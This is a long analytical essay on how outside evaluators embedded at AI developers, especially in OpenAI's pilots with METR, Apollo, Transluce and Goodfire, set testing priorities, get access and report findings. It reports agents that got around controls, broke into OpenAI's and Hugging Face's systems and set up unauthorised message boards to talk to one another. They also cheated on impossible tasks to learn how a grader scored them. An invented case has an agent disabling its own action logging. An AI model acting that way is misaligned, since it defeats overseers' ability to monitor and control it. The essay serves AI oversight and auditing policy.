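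This rule matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. Suppose the evaluator learns in its second week that the developer's staff have retired a test for sycophancy, and it asks for the old results. If the contract contains a fixed list of documents, the evaluator has to renegotiate. Under GovAI's rule, it gets the results unless the developer objects, for example because they contain users' private messages. The evaluator can then ask for a version without the messages.

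The European Commission must also give reasons when it rejects a complaint, but a court can check those reasons. An evaluator who gets a bad reason from a developer has to take the matter to someone with authority over the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest going to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if a serious concern remains unresolved.

### Testing the developer's claims

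Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for doing this inside the company, partly because outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs, which an outsider can't examine by prompting the model.

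Apollo Research concedes that developers know more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. It thinks outsiders can still contribute expertise in scheming, which they can develop by working with several companies. Outsiders can also inspect secret material and publish only a conclusion, which lends credibility to a developer's claim without revealing its methods.

A written claim gives both sides something definite to test and makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret the question after a bad result. But if a developer makes no claim about whether its model manipulates people, an evaluator who tests only the developer's claims will not assess manipulation. Testing written claims therefore works best if the evaluator can also propose its own claims and report which ones the developer declined to make.

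### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI already divided work with outsiders, describing independent laboratories as applying their own methods to "a particular frontier capability". For GPT-5, the subjects included scheming, offensive hacking and planning laboratory experiments. Each new agreement also divides the choices between OpenAI and the evaluator, but does so differently.

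METR has the clearest right to choose its own questions. OpenAI chose the training run to be assessed, its largest to date using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired results. Within that run, METR will "independently set assessment priorities", according to OpenAI's text, quoted by thezvi. It can sample versions of the model saved during training, read records of what the model did, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed, and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

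Here the company under review sets the limits and the reviewer chooses within them, which reverses the limited delegation that Holmström studied. METR can choose to focus on deception rather than sabotage, but it can't decide that a smaller training run deserves more attention.

The largest run is a sensible place to look because it probably has a strong influence on OpenAI's most capable models. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but in November they had not yet settled its scope.

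Apollo's agreement follows its claims-based design. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is roughly 100 weeks of staff time, compared with three for METR's pilot at Anthropic. Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors:

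- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can look only at models and periods that it has agreed with OpenAI, which creates a problem for the third claim. Suppose a model attempted subversion in one week out of ten, and Apollo may read the records for three of those weeks. If the three were chosen at random, Apollo would have a 30% chance of receiving the week with the attempt. If OpenAI helped choose them, nobody outside OpenAI could calculate the chance. One clear attempt would be enough to refute the claim, but if Apollo found none, it would have support only for a narrower claim about the weeks it saw.

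Transluce's assignment comes closest to reviewing OpenAI's testing priorities. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a high score). OpenAI describes the review as assessing both the quality and the coverage of its alignment tests, so Transluce could report that an important test is missing.

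But Transluce will see only "select" tests. If it finds none for sycophancy, it may not know whether OpenAI lacks such a test or didn't provide it. A complete list of OpenAI's alignment tests, even without their contents, would solve most of this problem and reveal few secrets. Transluce can partly make up for the missing information by running some of its own tests on the models available to it.

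The assignment also covers only alignment, so it doesn't examine whether OpenAI spends too little on biological risks. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would examine how test results affect decisions to release a model. This matters because a test does little good if a bad result can't stop a release. Transluce notes that the two sides haven't finalised the details.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. It will use its own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The project could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent check on the company's priorities.

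| Evaluator | What OpenAI fixed or agreed in advance | What the evaluator can decide | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | One large training run | Which misaligned behaviours to look for, and how | No broad survey of other runs |
| Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion; agreed models and periods | How to test the claims, within its access | A clean result covers only the material it saw |
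| Transluce | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models | How to judge the tests' quality and coverage | May not be able to tell a missing test from one it wasn't shown |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | How to apply its interpretability tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Records and conversations

OpenAI will let Apollo see relevant code and training data, and the reasoning and rewards recorded during some training runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo can also send prompts to versions of a model saved partway through training. This access lets Apollo learn far more than an outsider can from the finished product.

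OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely for being unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because a company could describe almost anything about an unreleased model as intellectual property. Apollo would also have to know what OpenAI withheld, and why, to notice a breach.

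Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to agree. This arrangement is still weaker than GovAI's, under which the evaluator would get the material by default.

A reviewer looking for untested risks may learn even more from talking to staff than from reading records, because an employee whose proposed test was rejected may never have written the proposal down. But OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An employee who worries about how managers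 will react is unlikely to come forward if OpenAI will be involved.

Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring some confirmation is reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. It is less reasonable for the confirmation to come from the company under review. Apollo has some protection, because it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

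### Who joins the team, for how long and at whose expense

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. Transluce says this lets OpenAI screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Companies do fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators and setting cooling-off periods, which limit where they may work after an assessment. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods.

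A company with the right to approve the evaluation team can still use it to exclude critics. The evaluator could reduce this risk by asking for written reasons whenever the company rejects someone, and by keeping the right to choose the replacement. If the company rejected three people in a row for vague reasons, the evaluator could then document this in its report.

The length of a visit affects whose priorities the evaluator follows, because unexpected findings take time to pursue. An evaluator with three weeks will probably spend them on the questions it agreed with the developer beforehand. Apollo's four months give it a better chance to notice something odd, form a hypothesis and test it, although the agreed claims still limit what it can investigate.

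Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, partly because models change so fast. Where that isn't yet feasible, they would accept repeated visits of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents. A company could rotate the individual evaluators so they don't come to share its staff's assumptions.

They also list unannounced visits as an option. A developer that knows the dates of an assessment can prepare for it, so an evaluator who may arrive at any time is more likely to see how the company normally works. The agreements OpenAI announced in November are all planned pilots.

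Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Working unpaid removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still has an incentive to get invited back, as it hopes to return in 2027 with broader access. Unpaid work also requires funding from elsewhere, which smaller evaluators may not have.

According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire is independent. But if OpenAI became an important customer for Goodfire's software, that could break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company it evaluates.

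Under its general rules, Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from an evaluation of it. A rule like this can prevent individual evaluators from profiting when a developer's shares rise, but it does not affect the evaluating organisation's own wish to keep working with the developer.

### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one about incentives in training and one about its other three claims. Each will set out the methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the redactions affect that conclusion.

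Apollo calls its freedom to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency". This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that readers may still struggle to check a conclusion without seeing the evidence. They would have to rely on Apollo's judgement, much as an investor relies on a financial auditor without seeing the company's invoices.

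Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disagreements over access or redactions to that committee.

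The ban on reporting about internal models fits badly with the purpose of embedding auditors with a developer. Apollo's main argument for embedded work is that dangerous behaviour may appear during internal use, long before a release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, but if it finds such behaviour there, it can tell the committee but not the public. The work would still be useful because the committee could act on the finding, but nobody outside could judge whether it had acted well.

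Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would indicate whether a redaction was important to the conclusions. The developer would also publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt and how. This response matters for testing priorities because a company could otherwise accept a report that identifies a missing test and never write the test.

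### The dispute over the November terms

Many of the objections are about the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI offers Apollo and Transluce contact with researchers who can provide context, while it mentions models and records when describing METR's access.

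Von Arx also objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These would help anyone check the developer's priorities, since staff may raise a worry there months before it appears in a formal document, if it ever does. But the messages also contain personal matters and commercial secrets unrelated to safety. OpenAI could partly address this concern by opening only the channels where staff discuss testing and incidents.

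Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve team members, choose interviewees and give each evaluator different terms, and calls the promise of "deep access" for Goodfire vague. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the evaluators' own announcements confirm several of the restrictions. Transluce, for example, states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

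Giving evaluators different terms is easier to defend than Mother Jones allows, because a team that studies one training run doesn't need the same records as a team that reviews tests. The differences become a problem when each evaluator gets a separate narrow task and nobody can look at how the tasks fit together. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's primary job. Amodei had given a similar reason for hosting evaluators at Anthropic.

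Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. They had been closely involved in METR's review of the Hugging Face breach and argued that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

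These three had direct knowledge of how OpenAI works with outsiders, which few other critics have, though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing them was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not that was justified, thezvi worries that current staff will now be more cautious with evaluators. In the new assessments, an approved employee who is afraid to speak freely may be no more useful than one the evaluators can't interview.

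OpenAI disputes the claim that access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that evaluators would get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and those most important for assessing key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to "deepen these relationships over time". The company also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learned informally.

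These replies answer some of the criticism. Four pilots with credible organisations are a real improvement on a week of testing before release, and nothing in the published terms stops OpenAI from widening them later. The lack of a formal standard is a weaker excuse, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Charnock and colleagues had set out detailed options within days of the forum's letter. OpenAI could have started from either and explained where it disagreed.

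EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo's right to explain the limits should at least stop OpenAI from presenting an inconclusive report as a clean result.

### The industry's case for letting developers set the scope

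The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, defends a larger role for the developer. It describes companies bringing in outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The right depth depends on the model, how people will use it, the risk involved and the assessor's qualifications. A few targeted checks may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. A model near a threshold might also need open-ended testing by assessors using their own methods.

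The forum distinguishes three purposes for an assessment. Confirmation checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, robustness work examines the developer's safety claims by different methods, and supplementation gives the developer extra expertise or staff. Under OpenAI's agreements, Transluce is mainly doing confirmation, METR is doing robustness work, Apollo is doing both, and Goodfire's project is closest to supplementation. A company that announces four outside assessments may therefore have received fewer than four independent opinions.

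The practical argument for the forum's approach is reasonable. Few organisations can do this work well, and a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and computing power. Having every evaluator examine every model would waste scarce experts' time on models that pose little danger. The developer's staff can also often tell an evaluator where its skills will be most useful.

The weakness is that the developer uses its own tests to judge how close a model is to a dangerous threshold, then decides on that basis how closely outsiders should look. If its tests underestimate the model, it will order a light review when the model needs a thorough one. The same problem affects the choice of subject, because a developer that has overlooked a risk won't think to hire anyone who specialises in it.

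The forum's account of confirmation includes a partial remedy, which is for reviewers to examine whether a set of tests omits particular kinds of task or user. The forum thinks this is most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. An evaluator could therefore ask to review the test plan before agreeing which tests to check. This would take the developer a few days and might change the scope of all the later work.

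A contract could also let the developer set the main subject while reserving some time for questions the evaluator chooses after seeing the records. Reserving a fifth of Apollo's roughly 100 staff-weeks would give it about 20 to spend on risks outside its four claims, almost seven times as long as METR's whole pilot at Anthropic. The reserved time would be much less useful without matching access, so the contract should apply GovAI's rule at least to that part of the work.

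## When to depart from the developer's priorities, and how to report it

An external reviewer that has reserved some time for its own questions can use a list of triggers, meaning facts that give it reason to examine one of the developer's priorities for itself. If it instead overrode the developer at every disagreement, it would lose the benefit of the developer's knowledge, and waiting for proof that the developer is wrong would often mean waiting until an accident happens. Courts take a similar approach with agencies, deferring by default but looking more closely in certain recognised circumstances.

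A trigger doesn't show that the developer chose badly. In *Heckler*, for example, Justice Marshall would have reviewed the FDA's decision and then upheld it. Once a trigger applies, the reviewer may accept the priority after a quick check, ask the developer for reasons, or run its own test.

### Triggers from administrative law

A reviewer has the clearest reason to depart from the developer's priorities when a law or public commitment names a risk. The reviewer can then apply that standard, just as a court can apply a statute that specifies when an agency must act. The reviewer should find the exact sentence, then look in the developer's plan for a test that could produce a bad result on that risk. The commitment must be specific enough to check, like OpenAI's commitment to add sycophancy tests to its release process, rather than a vague promise to take manipulation seriously.

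A developer may also have a policy of leaving a whole class of risk untested, much as an agency may abdicate its responsibilities. The reviewer can look at the last few models and ask staff what evidence would persuade them to test anything in the class. If they can't think of any, the omission is a policy even if nobody wrote it down. This test is less demanding than the courts' test for abdication, which is fair because the reviewer is only deciding whether to look more closely.

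Developers are sometimes right that a risk is someone else's responsibility, but not always. The railway board in *Seven County* had no power over oil drilling, but the EPA was wrong to claim that carbon dioxide fell outside its statute. The reviewer should ask whether the developer could reduce the risk by changing the model's training, safeguards, permissions or release. A developer can't secure a hospital's network, for example, but it can test whether its model follows malicious instructions hidden in a patient's file.

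Unexplained changes are another reason to depart from the developer's priorities, based on *FCC v. Fox*. The reviewer compares successive test plans and looks for a note about each dropped item. If the developer once considered a dropped risk serious, the note should explain why it no longer does. Otherwise, a sentence or two is enough.

When a developer gives a reason, the reviewer should ask what records would exist if the reason were true. If the developer ran out of time, an early schedule should include the test. If it thought the risk was low, someone should have recorded the evidence before the decision. A missing record proves little, because companies keep untidy files. A record that contradicts the stated reason, as in the census case, is much more serious, and the reviewer should check the developer's other reasons more carefully as a result.

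The last trigger is a refusal of access without a reason. Its nearest legal model is the European Commission's duty to explain why it rejects a complaint. Before applying this trigger, the reviewer should ask for more limited access, such as a redacted copy, a list of titles or a chance to read the document on a company laptop. A developer with a real concern about secrecy can usually agree to one of these. If it refuses them all and won't explain, the reviewer should treat the risk as untested.

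### Incidents, new abilities and irreversible harm

Courts mostly judge an agency's decision on the record the agency had at the time. AI models and their uses keep changing, so a reviewer also needs triggers for reconsidering a decision when new facts emerge. Charnock and colleagues suggest several, including serious incidents, failed safety controls, major gains in capability, and changes to an AI agent's tools or permissions.

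After a serious incident, the reviewer should ask whether the event contradicts an assumption behind the developer's ranking. Near misses count too, since a control that failed harmlessly once may fail again. After a jump in capability, the reviewer should check whether the reason for each omission still holds for the new model. Reasons based on what the model can't do are likely to go out of date first. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that many of these events are visible only inside the company, so the contract has to require the developer to report them.

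Irreparable harm should matter more to an AI reviewer than it does to a court reviewing an agency's priorities. Courts consider it when deciding whether to halt something temporarily, but it isn't one of their usual grounds for deferring less to an agency's priorities. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't recall the copies. A reviewer can check for this kind of harm by asking what the developer could still do a week after discovering it.

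Death is irreversible, so irreversibility alone would justify departing from the developer's priorities on many of the listed risks. It is more useful as a reason to act on weaker evidence of another trigger. An auditor might wait a month for the developer to explain why it dropped a test for factual errors, but should not wait that long if the dropped test was for biological weapons.

### The Hugging Face breach

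In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models were running under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main driver as a research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

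In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them.

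No customer was using the research model, so an evaluator who tested only models awaiting release would have missed it. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere.

Testing the public product could also have been misleading. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal settings. An outsider using those settings might have needed over a hundred times as many trials to see the same behaviour.

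OpenAI said it would now run its safety benchmarks on models it doesn't release. It also said it would alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and automatically pause work if a problem remained unresolved. The first change suggests that OpenAI had not routinely run those benchmarks on unreleased models. If so, a reviewer could have questioned leaving that whole class of risk untested.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that there were also earlier warnings. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository on 26 June and were using it to leave each other messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, replaced the repository with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by the next day. Several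 OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

An embedded evaluator who learned of the outage could have asked OpenAI to test, before the restart, whether agents could still communicate. This is easier to see in hindsight, and an evaluator who didn't know the repository well might have accepted OpenAI's repair. But after a control fails, it is sensible to fix the flaw that allowed the unwanted behaviour and also to test for that behaviour.

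### What METR and Redwood were asked to examine

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. This was separate from their review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. Two METR employees and one from Redwood agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
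3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR's proposal also covered whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement left out all three, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's planned repairs.

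The review also covered a narrow range of dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the evaluators to look only at 7–13 July. The formal review period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the evaluators read were from 7 July or later. They did not examine a further breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which happened after the period ended.

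The seven questions are good for establishing what happened. But the excluded questions matter more for deciding what OpenAI should test next, because an isolated failure requires different tests than a behavior that training has encouraged in many models.

The case for starting narrowly was reasonable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and a smaller one can give the public basic facts sooner. That justifies a narrow first review only if someone answers the remaining questions later. METR's November agreement covers a training run, not internal incidents.

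One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, commenting on a copy on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, with legislation to compel companies if necessary. The comparison is fair, since crash investigators don't need an airline's permission to investigate. Wijk and colleagues were more positive about OpenAI, which had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made nine researchers available.

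### What six days on site could not settle

The evaluators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work and received about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether the transcripts were missing anything, they later took a random sample of messages, which included 15 about the attack, and tried to find the agents that had written those 15. They found the agents for only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

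OpenAI invited the evaluators back twice, for six days on site in all, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. The evaluators estimated that these contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have described the incident from less than a third of that activity. Stating this limitation in their drafts warned readers and also prompted OpenAI to supply the missing data.

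OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, a sensible precaution, so the evaluators couldn't question it or test how it would behave in other circumstances. They also couldn't rule out that agents had altered some of the records.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the evaluators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysing agents made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and might have misled the evaluators without the evaluators noticing.

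The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and, more tentatively, of why they did it. It is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's other models would behave the same way, which was outside its scope.

### Three invented cases

In the first case, a developer plans to release a small, cheap model without testing it for help with chemical weapons. The law lists this risk, so a trigger applies. The developer explains that an outside laboratory tested its larger model four months ago and found it well below the danger threshold, and that the small model scored lower on all 12 chemistry tests that both models took. The reviewer confirms the scores and checks that the small model has no extra tools and had no extra training in chemistry. After a day's work, it accepts the omission on condition that the developer reopens the question if the model later gets either.

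Another company has tested three successive models to see whether their advice on job applications varies with the applicant's name. The plan for the fourth model omits this test without explanation. The harm to applicants could be serious, but the company can correct the model after release and earlier results were good, so the reviewer asks for an explanation within ten working days and doesn't yet run a test. If the developer has a better replacement, the reviewer can examine it. If the person who ran the test has left, the reviewer can offer to run it. If the latest results were bad and someone then removed the test, the reviewer has a much more serious problem to investigate.

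The third developer lets an AI agent change its internal servers without a person approving each command. It leaves the agent out of its safety framework because no customer will use it. The incident log shows that the agent has twice switched off a program that records its actions. An employee proposed testing whether it would do this deliberately. A manager refused, citing a shortage of computing power, although records show that a third of the company's processors were idle that week.

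Several triggers apply, and the agent could do damage before anyone noticed, so the reviewer runs its own test. It spends eight days building a simulated copy of the servers and running 300 independent trials. If the agent never disables the recording program, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that the agent would disable it in fewer than 1% of trials under those conditions. If the contract doesn't allow the test, the reviewer reports the risk as untested and takes the matter to the board.

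### Too many triggers for too few evaluators

A critic could object that nine triggers would overwhelm a small profession, because every major release brings some gain in capability and any large company has a few incidents a month. Independent testing is also expensive. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of free computing credits in six days at OpenAI, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire basic audit.

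The objection is not decisive, because most triggers need only a short check rather than a test, and the developer does most of the work of giving reasons. Suppose a reviewer has 20 days to spend on risks the developer omitted, and finds 20 such risks. Spending an hour on each takes two and a half days. If eight meet a trigger, requesting and checking the developer's reasons at half a day each takes another four days. If two still look serious, testing them for six days each takes 12. The total is 18.5 days, whereas testing all eight would take 48.

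If more than two risks remain, the reviewer should start with the most severe and least reversible, and list the others in its report as untested. Evaluators can also divide the work. For example, one may rely on another's recent biological tests if it has checked that the model and its settings haven't changed.

Triage can still go wrong when a skilled developer gives a plausible reason for omitting a risk that should have been tested, and a tired reviewer accepts it. Testing a few low-ranked omissions at random helps to reveal these mistakes. If a reviewer regularly leaves severe risks untested for lack of staff, triage can't solve the problem, and the developer or a public body has to pay for more evaluators.

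### Recording what the reviewer accepted

A report that lists only the tests the reviewer ran hides the most important uses of deference. Readers also need to know which of the developer's priorities the reviewer accepted, why, and what would change its mind. For the three invented cases, the entries might look like this:

| Developer's priority | Reviewer's decision | Basis | When to reconsider |
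|---|---|---|---|
| No separate chemical weapons test for the small model | Accepted | Outside test of the larger model; lower scores on 12 shared tests | New tools or more training in chemistry |
| Dropped the test of job-application advice | Undecided; asked for reasons | No explanation in the records | When the developer replies, or after ten working days |
| No test of the internal agent | Rejected; ran 300 trials | Two incidents, and a reason that the records contradict | Any change to the agent or its permissions |

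An auditor should write "accepted" only if it examined the developer's reason for leaving out a risk. If it simply followed the contract, it should write "outside the agreed scope", since readers may otherwise think it agreed with the omission.

Brundage and colleagues want each report to state which risks or information were excluded and why, such as limited resources or refused access. This goes further than California's AB 1405, which covers only matters within the agreed scope. A statement of these limits is more useful if it also explains how they affect the conclusion. For example, "We read transcripts covering about 30% of the activity, so we may have missed important events" is much more informative than "We had limited access."

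### Qualified conclusions

Under the international standard ISA 705, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence about one important part of a company's accounts gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the possible effects of that part. If those effects could be widespread, the auditor gives no opinion, which is called a disclaimer of opinion. An auditor who has the evidence and finds serious, widespread errors gives an adverse opinion.

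An AI evaluator could similarly find that a developer's biological tests support its safety claim "except for laboratory troubleshooting, which we could not examine". If the evaluator couldn't find out which models the developer was running, it should decline to give an overall conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 and its American counterpart. But under those standards, an auditor generally qualifies or withholds its opinion without assuming that the missing evidence is bad. This milder rule seems better for most AI reviews. An unexplained refusal is some evidence of a problem, but lawyers also refuse to share many harmless documents. The reviewer can withhold a favourable conclusion without claiming that the model is dangerous.

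The developer should be able to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting the developer's comments and, where appropriate, including them in the final record so that readers can see how the auditor handled each objection.

### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers may both find no serious problem, even though one spent three weeks with the finished model and the other a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. They describe their cost estimates as loose.

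| Level | Typical length and cost | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Careless practices and selectively reported results in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; long-running concealment |
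| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

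At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system and takes most of the developer's statements at face value, so it depends heavily on the developer's priorities and should make that clear. At AAL-3, all the developer's activities are in scope by default and the auditor may examine any area of concern, so it doesn't need the developer's list of risks to decide where to look.

The AAL should apply to a stated conclusion, because a review can examine one subject thoroughly without covering others. For example, Apollo's four months at OpenAI may be long enough for AAL-2, but its four claims about subversion cover much less than the company-wide review that level requires. A reader who saw only "AAL-2" might think Apollo had also assessed biological risk.

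### Marking redactions that matter

Developers have good reasons to remove some details, such as a security weakness they haven't fixed. A redaction is material if seeing the removed text would change a reader's conclusion or how confident the reader should be in it. The evaluator should mark every material redaction and describe its effect, even if it can't reveal the content.

Wijk and colleagues' report on Hugging Face is a fairly good model. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". OpenAI also limited the evaluators to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. Charnock and colleagues note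 that METR was less precise in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which doesn't mark every place where METR removed supporting context.

The protection for scope and terms matters most for testing priorities. OpenAI agreed to it at the outset, so the evaluators could list the questions they had not examined. If a contract let the developer redact this list, a narrow review could look complete.

Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about what is material. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Someone who doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, such as a regulator or a second evaluator, could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted version. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the board and sometimes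 to regulators, and having the auditor confirm that any public summary is fair.

### Taking a concern to the board or government

Publishing a finding may be too slow if a model is about to be released, and it may reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. When METR told Anthropic about a bug that left some AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But METR's public report doesn't describe any formal procedure for handling a refusal.

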